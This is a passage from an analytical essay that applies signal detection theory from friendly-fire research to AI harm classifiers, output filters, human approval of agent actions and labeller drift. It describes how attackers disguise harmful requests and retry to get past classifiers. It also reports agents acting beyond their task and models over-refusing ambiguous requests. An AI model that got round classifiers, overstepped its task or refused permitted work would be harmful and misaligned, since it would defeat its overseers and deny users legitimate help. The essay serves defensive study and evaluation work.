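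Everyone also played the blocks in the same order, which mixes the effect of each cue with practice, fatigue and memory of earlier tricks. The first and last blocks had similar hit rates, so steady improvement is unlikely. But participants who had just seen friends in olive uniforms might have distrusted uniforms in the next block. The participants were not trained soldiers, and they shot roughly one friend in five even when every cue was reliable. Soldiers might set a different threshold or weigh the cues differently. Until someone runs a stronger study, commanders have little reason to expect that people will become more careful on their own when friends look like enemies.

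### Requests that carry the wrong cue

People also differ in how many cues they use. *Prise de décision en identification au combat* (Bryant, 2010) describes earlier experiments in which volunteers learned to classify simulated aircraft from four imperfect cues. Among those who followed a recognizable strategy, about half relied on the most predictive cue and the rest combined several.

People's choice of strategy seems to depend on which cue is most informative. *Decision rules for pictorial threat classification* (Bryant, 2009) reports an experiment with pictures of soldiers in which the most informative cue was the uniform in one set of pictures and the less noticeable helmet in another. People tended to use one cue when the uniform was most informative and to combine cues when the helmet was. Bryant had not expected such a large difference and offered this dependence on the cue only as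 a possible explanation.

A harm classifier that relies on alarming words takes a similar shortcut. It works when harmful requests contain those words and harmless ones don't. Network defenders who used words such as "exploit" in Campbell and colleagues' test were like friends in olive uniforms, and the disguised harmful requests in Mishra and colleagues' test were like enemies in Canadian camouflage.

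Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other. A classifier that weighed more of the text could reduce both, because each of these requests has a correct label, which the rest of its wording often reveals.

### The same words from two people

Other requests are harmless from one person and harmful from another, even when the wording is identical. A question about how a poison acts could come from a nurse or a poisoner. For such knowledge, usually called dual-use, *Blind Refusal* (2026) uses a practical test of whether someone could take the dangerous knowledge from a helpful answer and do harm with it in a completely different setting.

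Suppose 1,000 people send the same question and one of them means harm. A classifier that reads only the text gives all 1,000 the same score, so it must block them all or allow them all. Blocking causes 999 false refusals, and allowing causes one missed harm. Blocking is therefore right only if the missed harm is more than 999 times as bad as a false refusal. The threshold determines whether everyone is blocked or allowed, but it can't separate the harmful sender from the others. Within this group the hit rate always equals the false-alarm rate, so d′ is zero.

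This limits the accuracy of any classifier that reads only text. If a fifth of harmful requests are worded exactly like harmless ones, no training can raise the hit rate above 80% unless the system also refuses everyone who sends the harmless versions. Doing better requires either evidence from outside the request, such as a verified identity or the person's earlier requests, or an answer that helps the nurse without helping the poisoner.

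In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write such answers. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. They scored the helpfulness of each answer from 20 models on a scale from 0 to 1, counting unsafe answers as 0. The average score was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. These averages include the malicious prompts, which often leave little room for safe help, but the average on ambiguous prompts alone was only 0.48.

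Most of the loss on ambiguous prompts came from unsafe answers rather than overcautious ones. When a model stayed safe on both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a task, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one. Keeping an answer general did not reliably make it safe, because a general explanation can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Models gave unsafe answers much less often when they first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it.

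Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the prompts, graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so the ranking deserves some caution. The malicious prompts were also easier to recognize than many real ones because their wording revealed the intent, whereas a real poisoner can send the ambiguous version.

### Cases that belong partly to both sides

Some cases remain unclear even when we know who is asking and why. Fuzzy signal detection theory lets such a case belong partly to both classes. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, illustrate this with air traffic control. Under the legal definition they use, two aircraft are in conflict when they are within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. But if many aircraft are climbing and descending, a controller may already treat a pair 8 miles apart as a conflict to some degree.

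Each case gets a value s, from 0 for entirely harmless to 1 for entirely harmful. Each response gets a value r, from 0 for a definite no to 1 for a definite yes. Every case is then divided among the four outcomes:

hit = the smaller of s and r

miss = s − r, or 0 if that is negative

false alarm = r − s, or 0 if that is negative

correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

The hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of 1 − s. The usual formulas then give d′ and c.

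A system that can only block or allow has an r of 1 or 0. Blocking a case with an s of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm. The table scores four decisions this way.

| s | Decision | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Allow | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | Block | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | Block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
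| Total | | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The hit rate is 1.6/1.8, or 89%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.4/2.2, or 18%. The system loses points even though it blocked exactly the cases that were more harmful than harmless. It could avoid this only by giving graded responses.

Szalma and Hancock, who call fuzzy signal detection theory "not a panacea", found the same penalty in the experiments in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*. Small groups judged how long a grey square stayed on a screen. The ordinary and fuzzy methods scored the same key presses, so any difference in sensitivity came from the scoring, not from how well people saw. When people answered on a seven-point scale, fuzzy scoring usually gave the higher sensitivity. One participant's d′ was 0.36 by the ordinary method and 1.11 by the fuzzy one. When people could answer only yes or no, the advantage reversed, and another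 participant's d′ was about 1.1 by the ordinary method and 0.8 by the fuzzy one.

The theory is also easy to apply to the wrong kind of doubt. In *Application Of Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, Szalma, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2006) blended pictures of American and Iraqi tanks and asked people how far each image differed from an American tank. Forcing them to answer yes or no impaired their performance in the fuzzy analysis. But a real tank belongs wholly to one side, and a gunner who sees a blurred shape just doesn't know which. Similarly, the identical question from the nurse and the poisoner is harmless 999 times and harmful once, rather than slightly harmful every time. The probability P in the cost formula already covers that kind of doubt.

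Fuzzy scoring is more useful when informed people disagree about whether something is harmful. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human annotators judged 11.33% of responses safe in a sample of 76 that an automated judge had labelled unsafe.

If developers scored classifiers against the judge's labels, a classifier that agreed perfectly with the humans would seem to miss about 11% of harmful responses.

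Someone still has to choose s for each case. For aircraft separation, s can be based on physical distance, but harm has no such scale. Developers could set s to the share of reviewers who call a request harmful, though this would depend on who the reviewers were. A simpler check is to calculate d′ twice, counting borderline cases first as harmless and then as harmful. For one of Szalma and Hancock's participants, reclassifying the middle duration in this way changed the ordinary d′ from 0.80 to 0.97. If the two calculations rank a pair of classifiers differently, the ranking depends on how the borderline cases are labelled.

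### Training answers away from the threshold

A company can't control how users phrase their requests, but it can train its model to write answers that are easy to classify. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) argue that training a model only to avoid being blocked by an output filter can push its answers to just below the filter's threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes.

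Their argument starts from the expected value of one answer. Let t be the probability that the answer is harmful, u its value to the user, and λ the loss from blocking it if it is harmless. Showing a harmful answer causes a loss of 1. The expected value is u − t if the filter shows the answer and −λ(1 − t) if the filter blocks it. If u is constant, this value falls as t rises to the blocking threshold, then increases as t rises further.

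Even with the best threshold, the answers closest to it are worth the least. With a u of 0.5 and a λ of 1, for example, the best threshold is 75%. An answer with a 5% chance of being harmful is then worth 0.45, one at 75% is worth −0.25, and one at 95% is worth −0.05.

Ball and Haupt trained four small open models on 7,880 prompts, including jailbreaks, ordinary instructions and harmful questions. The training rewarded helpful answers that the filter, Llama Guard 2, scored as either clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4.1 then graded the filtered systems on 1,000 new prompts, rating helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3.

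| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in the smallest Qwen model and in Gemma, and the changes in the other two could be due to chance. These are good results, but they compare the trained models with the same models before training. The study had no second set of models trained only to avoid being blocked, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from staying away from the threshold and how much from ordinary safety training.

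In one variation, the researchers removed the reward for helpfulness. The three larger models did about as well as before, but the smallest began refusing nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. In the other variation, the researchers rewarded blatantly harmful answers to harmful prompts because they thought the filter would catch them more easily. The filter did block far more answers, but it missed enough that harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness fell in all of them.

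Like a safe corridor for returning aircraft, the method makes friendly behaviour easier to recognize. It depends on the filter's confident scores being correct, so it gives no protection against a harmful answer that the filter confidently scores as safe. It also does not reveal who is asking a dual-use question.

### Opponents who adapt and retry

Signal detection theory assumes that the two curves stay fixed while someone chooses a threshold, but opponents change their behaviour, which moves their curve. Bryant and Smith point out that friendly forces don't imitate the enemy on purpose, whereas enemies who hide among civilians deliberately imitate them. Adaptation therefore tends to push the harmful curve towards the harmless one.

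A classifier with a d′ of 3 and its threshold midway between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests catches 93% of the harmful ones and refuses 7% of the harmless ones. If attackers learn to lower their scores by one standard deviation, d′ drops to 2 and the classifier catches only 69% of harmful requests. It still refuses 7% of harmless requests, because innocent users haven't changed, so a company that tracks only false refusals wouldn't notice the drop.

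Opponents can also try again. If a classifier misses a fraction m of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Ball and Haupt cite earlier research in which attacks on leading classifiers succeeded about 5% of the time for new kinds of harm. At that rate, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success.

| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
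|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds below 5%, the classifier would have to catch about 99.7% of individual attempts. With a d′ of 3, it would then refuse about 42% of harmless requests, compared with 9% if it caught 95% of attempts. Limiting the number of attempts may therefore be a much less burdensome defence against persistence for innocent users than moving the threshold.

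Real attempts are rarely independent. Resending identical text achieves nothing if the classifier always gives it the same score. If the 5% average arose because one attacker in twenty always succeeded and the others never did, an attacker's chance of success would still be 5% after 20 attempts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better than 64% chance. Small changes of wording can matter even without such learning, since Uppaal and colleagues found that models' safety on ambiguous prompts was unstable when only the phrasing changed.

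Retrying also changes what a hit rate means. If every attacker fails 19 times and succeeds on the twentieth attempt, the classifier has blocked 95% of harmful requests but stopped none of the attackers. Developers who report a hit rate per request should therefore also report the share of attackers stopped within a stated number of attempts.

A hit rate measured on a fixed set of attacks can also become outdated even if the classifier doesn't change. If a test set has 20 equally common types of disguise, and the classifier always catches 19 of them and always misses the other, its measured hit rate is 95%. Once attackers discover which disguise works and all switch to it, the hit rate in live traffic falls to zero.

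## How expectation and time pressure move a person's threshold

A person's threshold can move without anyone deciding to move it, unlike a classifier's, which stays where its operators set it. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, give the example of a pilot who hears that only the enemy is north of a river and then fires too soon at the first possible target there. They believe that expectation played a major role near Nasiriyah in 2003, when two American A-10 jets attacked U.S. Marines. A Marine captain, unaware that dozens of Marines were in the area, had given the pilots blanket approval to attack it.

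Experiments can measure how far expectation moves a person's threshold, because researchers can change how common enemies are and keep everything else the same.

### Shooting at a figure in a doorway

In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) gave 13 university students a laser gun each and stationed them in a hallway. Every four seconds, a research assistant in a balaclava and a baseball cap stepped into a doorway about six metres away and stayed in view for about a second and a half. The assistant wore the cap backwards to represent an enemy and forwards to represent a friend, and aimed a gun at the participant in both cases. Each participant did the task twice, with 180 appearances each time, of which 89% were enemies in one version and 11% in the other.

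| | Enemies common (89%) | Enemies rare (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Friends shot | 33% | 1% |
| Enemies missed | 1% | 1% |
| Average time to fire | 1.11 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| d′ | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| c | −0.94 | 0 |
| Best c for that d′, if both errors are equally bad | −0.76 | 0.45 |

The last three rows are calculated from the group averages. A typical participant shot six or seven of the roughly 20 friends they met when enemies were common, and one or two of the roughly 160 they met when enemies were rare. Participants who fired faster shot more friends (a correlation of −0.64 between response time and friends shot).

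### How much of the shift was sensible

Someone who expects mostly enemies should fire on weaker evidence. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold (β*) is 0.12 when 89% of figures are enemies and 8.1 when 11% are. In the version with 89% enemies, participants had a d′ of 2.8 and a threshold only slightly lower than the best one. With the best threshold, they would still have shot 27% of friends, and their total mistakes would have fallen only from 4.5% of trials to 4.4%.

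But the same people, looking at the same caps in the same doorway, had a d′ of 4.7 when enemies were rare. With that d′ and the best threshold for 89% enemies, they would have shot about 3% of friends. The higher proportion of enemies therefore justifies a rise from 1% to 3%, and the rest of the rise to 33% needs another explanation.

The d′ of 4.7 is uncertain because the whole group missed only about three enemies in that version. If the few misses in both versions were lapses of attention, d′ may not have changed. But a false-alarm rate of 33% would then mean a c of about −1.9, which is even harder to justify when the best value was −0.45. Soldiers would also usually consider killing a friend worse than missing one enemy, which calls for a higher threshold than the formula gives, since it treats the two errors as equally bad.

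A second experiment, reported in *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014), tested low, middle and high proportions of enemies. Students moved through the rooms of a building where people wearing hats were enemies. They shot friends at similar rates when 11% and 50% of the people were enemies, but much more often when 89% were. The researchers suggested that firing may become automatic beyond some breaking point.

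These results can't establish a breaking point. The analysis covered seven participants, and each saw only about four friends in the 89% condition. The share of friends shot would also rise at an accelerating rate if people set their thresholds sensibly. At a d′ of 2.8, people using the best thresholds would shoot about 2% of friends when 11% of figures are enemies, 8% when half are, and 27% when 89% are.

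Computer tasks allow more trials. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016), students pressed a key for one kind of robot and held back for another. When 95% of the pictures required a key press, they wrongly pressed for about 70% of the others. Their responses sped up most as the share of pictures requiring a press rose from 65% to 80%. In his doctoral thesis, *Friendly fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), Wilson reports that errors increase markedly when the proportion of enemies reaches about two-thirds.

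### Failing to stop a prepared response

Wilson and his co-authors argue that repeated firing makes the trigger pull a prepared movement, which a person must actively stop when a friend appears. The shooter may recognize the friend and still fail to stop in time. This explains why the fastest shooters made the most mistakes. It also fits an earlier finding, cited in the 2016 study, that people doing this kind of task noticed 99.1% of their wrong responses.

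In a related account, people choose between responding to anything that appears and checking what it is first. Responding to anything is faster, and it is nearly always right when targets are common. In the robot task, students reported thinking more about the task as key presses became more common, which fits the idea that they chose a strategy better than the idea that their minds wandered.

Biggs and Pettijohn (2022), in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, tested the idea with realistic weapons and existing military training scenarios. They first measured several mental abilities in separate tasks. The ability to stop a response predicted unintended casualties better than response speed did, but response speed better predicted how many rounds people fired. The link between stopping ability and casualties remained after the researchers controlled for marksmanship.

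This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that improving people's ability to stop would save lives, but a training experiment could. Researchers at Duke University ran one with a video game. *Brain training may help avoid civilian casualties* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that their results suggest practice in stopping may help people avoid shooting civilians.

### Deciding on less evidence

Time pressure can also cause mistakes before any movement begins. Psychologists often model a quick decision as evidence that builds up noisily from a starting point between two boundaries, here "shoot" and "don't shoot". The person decides when the evidence reaches one of them. Expecting enemies moves the starting point closer to "shoot". Time pressure moves both boundaries closer to the starting point, so either decision takes less evidence.

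Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood (2023), in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, fitted this model to threat judgments made with and without time pressure. Time pressure lowered the amount of evidence people required, but did not change how quickly they took in information or which answer they leaned towards at the start.

In signal detection terms, this looks like a loss of sensitivity, although the person sees as well as before and is only deciding on less evidence. If the starting point is midway between the boundaries, the log-odds of a correct decision are proportional to the distance to each boundary. For someone who is right 95% of the time, halving that distance would lower accuracy to 81% and d′ from 3.3 to 1.8.

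In the doorway experiment, participants probably both leaned towards firing and decided on less evidence. This is an inference, because Biggs and colleagues varied time pressure but not the share of enemies. Faster responses don't always reduce sensitivity. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel under threat of an electric shock responded sooner and with less confidence, but distinguished friends from enemies as well as before.

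The two accounts suggest different remedies. A stiffer penalty for shooting friends might persuade people to wait for more evidence, but it would do less to stop someone whose finger is already moving. A short enforced delay should help in both cases. In earlier research described in the 2016 study, people who had to move a mouse pointer to a target before clicking on it responded more slowly and made fewer mistakes.

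### Why people miss rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists face the opposite mix, since almost every bag or scan they check is harmless. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in c was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, and d′ did not change reliably. The shifts tended to be largest in the smaller studies, so the true average may be lower.

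These results agree with the shooting experiments, because in both cases people lean towards the answer that is usually right. They are therefore more likely to shoot a friend when most figures are enemies, and to miss a weapon when most bags are harmless. Habit may contribute in both tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that part of the effect can come from a motor bias towards answering "absent".

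When targets are rare, the threshold that minimizes total errors can miss many of them. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2 and 10% of cases are harmful. This threshold misses 54% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Its total error rate is 7%, compared with 16% for a threshold at the midpoint. The lower-error threshold is still a bad choice if a missed weapon is much worse than an unnecessary bag search.

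Feedback can change which way rarity moves a person's threshold. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes experiments in which people who got no feedback called more purplish dots "blue" as blue dots became rarer, and judged more research proposals unethical as clearly unethical ones became rarer. In their own study, Lyu and colleagues tested novices and medical experts on images of blood cells. When they got feedback after every answer, both groups became less willing to call a cell cancerous as cancerous cells became rarer, but without feedback neither group changed much.

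The effect can outlast the work that caused it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed judgments of skin lesions from hundreds of users of a medical labelling app. People became stricter after a set with few cancers and more lenient after a set with many, but only if the first set had come with feedback. The length of the gap between sets, which could exceed a day, made no significant difference.

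### People who approve an agent's actions

A person who supervises a coding agent sees a long run of harmless requests and presses "approve" almost every time. Both accounts predict that this person will miss a rare dangerous request, because they expect to approve and are already prepared to press the button. Anthropic's paid testers were in this position, and they stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

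In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users of one permission system wrote their own rules about what an agent could do. The agent still took 148 actions beyond its task, 133 of which users had personally approved. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving more than growing trust.

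Some of these people may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

To test habit directly, researchers would show everyone the same dangerous commands and vary only how many harmless commands came first and how easy it was to approve a command. Wilson's thesis suggests that people may find it harder to stop a response that is easier to trigger. One-key approval should therefore let more dangerous commands through than a prompt that requires the user to type the name of the file at risk.

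### Labellers and the classifiers they train

People who label training data can pass a shifted threshold on to a classifier. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, with 290 people labelling blood cells on the same app that Wolfe used. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, which they used to give labellers feedback. They varied how many of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, and whether labellers gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities.

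When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells they were asked to label. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image reduced this to 28%, and an image classifier trained on the combined labels missed 24%. When half the feedback images were cancerous, individuals, combined labels and classifiers all missed fewer cancerous cells but produced more false alarms.

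Extra votes don't always help. In an earlier experiment where 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. If each labeller independently misses 60% of harmful cases, a majority vote of nine labellers will miss 73%.

A reviewer deciding whether to suspend an account should consider how common abuse is, but a labeller should not if developers will later correct the classifier's scores for the base rate, because the rarity of harm would then count twice. Tests may not reveal this mistake. If the same people label the test set, the classifier's outputs will match their shifted standard and seem accurate.

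Epping and colleagues did not study content moderation, and they warn that the effect may differ there. The claim that the mix of flagged AI traffic shifts reviewers' standards is therefore a prediction. In the earlier example of five agents, reviewers would find real cheating in 42% of agent A's flags and 99% of agent D's. Agent D's reviewers would be in a similar position to participants who met enemies 89% of the time, and might confirm the rare false alarm out of habit.

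Changing a classifier's threshold could cause a similar shift in its reviewers. A higher threshold sends them a queue with a larger share of real harm, which may make them more likely to call borderline cases harmful. If developers then retrain the classifier on those labels, it will score borderline requests higher and partly undo the change. Reviewers could also become less likely to call borderline cases harmful. Many probably never learn whether they were right, and people without feedback sometimes widen a category when examples of it become rare.

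Researchers could test this by hiding the same set of AI conversations, labelled by a panel of experts, in two queues, one with 5% harmful cases and one with 50%. Half the reviewers of each queue would get feedback. Comparing d′ and c on the shared conversations would show whether reviewers' thresholds had moved. Training a separate classifier on each group's labels would show how much of any shift carried over to the classifiers. The experiment would need about 290 judgments of harmful conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 20% to 30%. In practice it would need more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

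### Signs of drift in current labelling

Standards can also change gradually over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The researchers kept only votes on models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so new voters can't explain all of the increase. But in 2024 people were as likely as before to prefer the stronger model.

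These voters judged quality rather than harm. If harm labels behave the same way, answers to "Is this harmful?" will drift more than answers to "Which of these is more harmful?", so a company that needs stable labels over several years should collect some comparisons.

There is little evidence on harm labels themselves. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites earlier findings that judgments of abusive language shift between labelling sessions. Its own experiment used 24,783 labelled tweets, but the data did not record how accurate each labeller was over time, so the researchers had to simulate the drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the human preference data used to train chatbots usually do not record what raters had seen before or how long they had been working.

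Working faster is not a reliable sign of poor labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and labellers gave longer runs of the same answer. But they had spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. Agreement is a limited check, though, because labellers will still agree if their standards all shift together.

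### Keeping a standard in place

Companies can try to move reviewers' thresholds deliberately. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered known targets through a search task and told people afterwards that a target had been there. People then found more of the real targets. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The benefit depended on how closely the inserted targets resembled the real ones, so inserting last year's jailbreaks may do little to help reviewers notice a new kind. The method can also raise false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes this problem in an earlier version that used short bursts of frequent targets.

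Developers can instead correct the labels afterwards. Epping and colleagues did this for the labellers who gave probabilities. They first recalibrated each person's answers separately. When targets were rare in the feedback, this step alone raised individual miss rates to around 60%, because a well-calibrated but unsure person seldom gives a rare condition more than a 50% chance. They then averaged nine answers per image and adjusted the averages to fit the images whose correct labels were known. This cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

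To correct for drift over months, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from votes on other models that had not changed and subtracted it, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A moderation team could do the same with a fixed set of old cases mixed into each month's work. Teams that label with language models need such a set too, because providers update their models. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends checking every update against cases with known labels.

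The fixed set has to be large enough to reveal a shift in an annotator's threshold. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked writing they found annoying, and each saw 80 items twice without being told. In one group of items, one annotator's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Yet only two of that person's 80 repeated items changed to "annoying", too few to confirm a shift. A team checking harm labels would learn more by repeating borderline cases, since a small shift in threshold rarely changes the label of a clear case.

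## How people use an imperfect identification aid

An identification aid is a system that helps a person judge whether a target is friendly. A soldier's rifle may carry one that queries the target for a friendly signal. A classifier that flags conversations for a moderator is similar. The aid's output changes how likely the target is to be an enemy before the user has looked closely, so it should move the user's threshold, much as the share of enemies did in the shooting experiments. Anyone who knows the aid's error rates can calculate how far the threshold should move.

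### How far advice should move a threshold

Suppose an aid signals "enemy" for 90% of enemies and 10% of friends, and "friend" for the rest. An "enemy" signal then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a "friend" signal has one of 1/9. If the aid's mistakes are independent of the user's, the message adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio (LR) to the user's own evidence:

log-odds of an enemy = ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln(LR of own evidence) + ln(LR of message)

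An "enemy" signal therefore reduces the evidence the user needs from their own eyes, and a "friend" signal increases it. With bell curves of equal spread, the user's criterion should move by

change in c = −ln(LR of message)/d′

Here d′ is the user's own sensitivity. People who see poorly should move further, because their own evidence deserves less weight.

Without an aid, a user with a d′ of 2 who meets equal numbers of friends and enemies and considers both errors equally bad should set c at 0. With the 90% aid, ln 9 is 2.2, and dividing by d′ gives 1.1, so c should be −1.1 after an "enemy" signal and +1.1 after a "friend" signal. An aid that is right only 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so c should move by only 0.2 in either direction.

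| What the user does | Correct decisions, 90% aid | Correct decisions, 60% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 84% | 84% |
| Always obeys the aid | 90% | 60% |
| Moves c by the right amount | 93% | 85% |
| Moves c by the amount that suits the other aid | 88% | 77% |

The user and the 90% aid do better together than either does alone. The 60% aid adds less than one percentage point even when the user weights it perfectly, and a user who gives it as much weight as a 90% aid deserves would do better without it.

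These figures are upper limits for most real pairs, because a disguise that fools the aid may also fool the user.

### Too much trust and too little

Misuse means relying on automation more than its accuracy justifies, and disuse means relying on it less than its accuracy justifies. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, takes both terms from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse, also known as automation bias, includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the automation raised no alarm.

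The Patriot crews who trusted their software in 2003 are an example of misuse. The crew of the cruiser Vincennes may be an example of disuse, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, measured both errors in the laboratory. They asked 91 students to decide whether each of 226 slides of military terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Kogler reports that misuse exceeded disuse even when the aid was very unreliable, and that the students were not especially sensitive to its reliability.

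The second finding is more worrying. If we define misuse as the user's error rate when the aid is wrong, and disuse as the error rate when it is right, even an ideal user shows more misuse than disuse. In the example above, the ideal user's misuse and disuse rates are 54% and 2% with the 90% aid, and 21% and 11% with the 60% aid. The gap should therefore shrink sharply as the aid gets worse, so people who respond to a 60% aid much as they would to a 90% one are relying on it too much.

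### A live-fire test

Dzindolet and colleagues wanted the work repeated in a more realistic setting, and Kogler repeated it on a rifle range. Twelve U.S. military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets that were 75 to 200 metres away and stayed up for three or four seconds. Each run had ten enemy targets in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friendly targets in standard Army camouflage.

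The soldiers pressed a switch on the rifle to query a target and heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. In some runs, all five friendly targets answered the query. In others only three did, which Kogler called 60% reliability, and in the rest the soldiers had no aid. The soldiers always knew which kind of run they were in. They also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

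| Light through goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, all answer | Friends shot, three of five answer | Share of non-answering friends shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| 10% | 37% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 68% | 0% | 28% | 71% |

With the perfect aid, the soldiers made none of these mistakes in 180 appearances of friends. They missed about 12% of enemies overall, with no significant difference between the aids. The aid also did not slow them down, even though each query took 1.9 seconds. They took 3.3 seconds to fire at an enemy with it and 3.4 seconds without it.

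Kogler saw misuse of the aid in the runs where some friends did not answer. After those runs, soldiers with the darkest goggles said they had relied mainly on the aid, and they had shot more friends than soldiers with clear goggles. But the last column of the table, calculated from Kogler's raw counts, suggests a different reading. The calculation assumes that soldiers shot only friends who had not answered, which is very likely because nobody shot more than two friends in any of these runs and nobody shot an answering friend when the aid was perfect.

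On that assumption, soldiers shot 53% of the friends who did not answer, compared with 46% of friends without an aid. With 12 soldiers and 72 such friends, this difference could easily be due to chance. The soldiers therefore seem to have held fire when they heard "friend" and otherwise decided much as they would have without an aid.

An ideal user would have become more willing to fire after "unknown", because every enemy produced that message and only two in five friends did. If soldiers weighed the two errors as they had without the aid, the formula above implies that, with the clearest goggles, the share of non-answering friends who were shot should have risen from 33% to about 54%. It rose only to 38%. This looks more like mild disuse of the "unknown" message than misuse, and it meant that fewer friends were shot.

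Kogler's "60%" also means something different from Dzindolet's. His aid gave the right message for all ten enemies and three of the five friends (60%), so 87% of its messages were correct, and "friend" was always correct. A soldier told only that the aid was "60% reliable" would also need to know which kind of error it made to judge how much to trust each message. Reviewers need the same information when a developer tells them that a classifier is "95% accurate".

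### Maps that are ten seconds late

An aid can also give information that is slightly out of date. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared a map that shows where friends are with a device that queries the target. They used the same kind of modified computer game as in their experiment on borrowed cues. In the first experiment, 24 people each played with no aid, with a rifle-mounted light that turned blue when they queried a friend, and with a hand-held map that showed friends as blue dots.

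Both aids raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, and the experiment found no significant difference between them in either respect.

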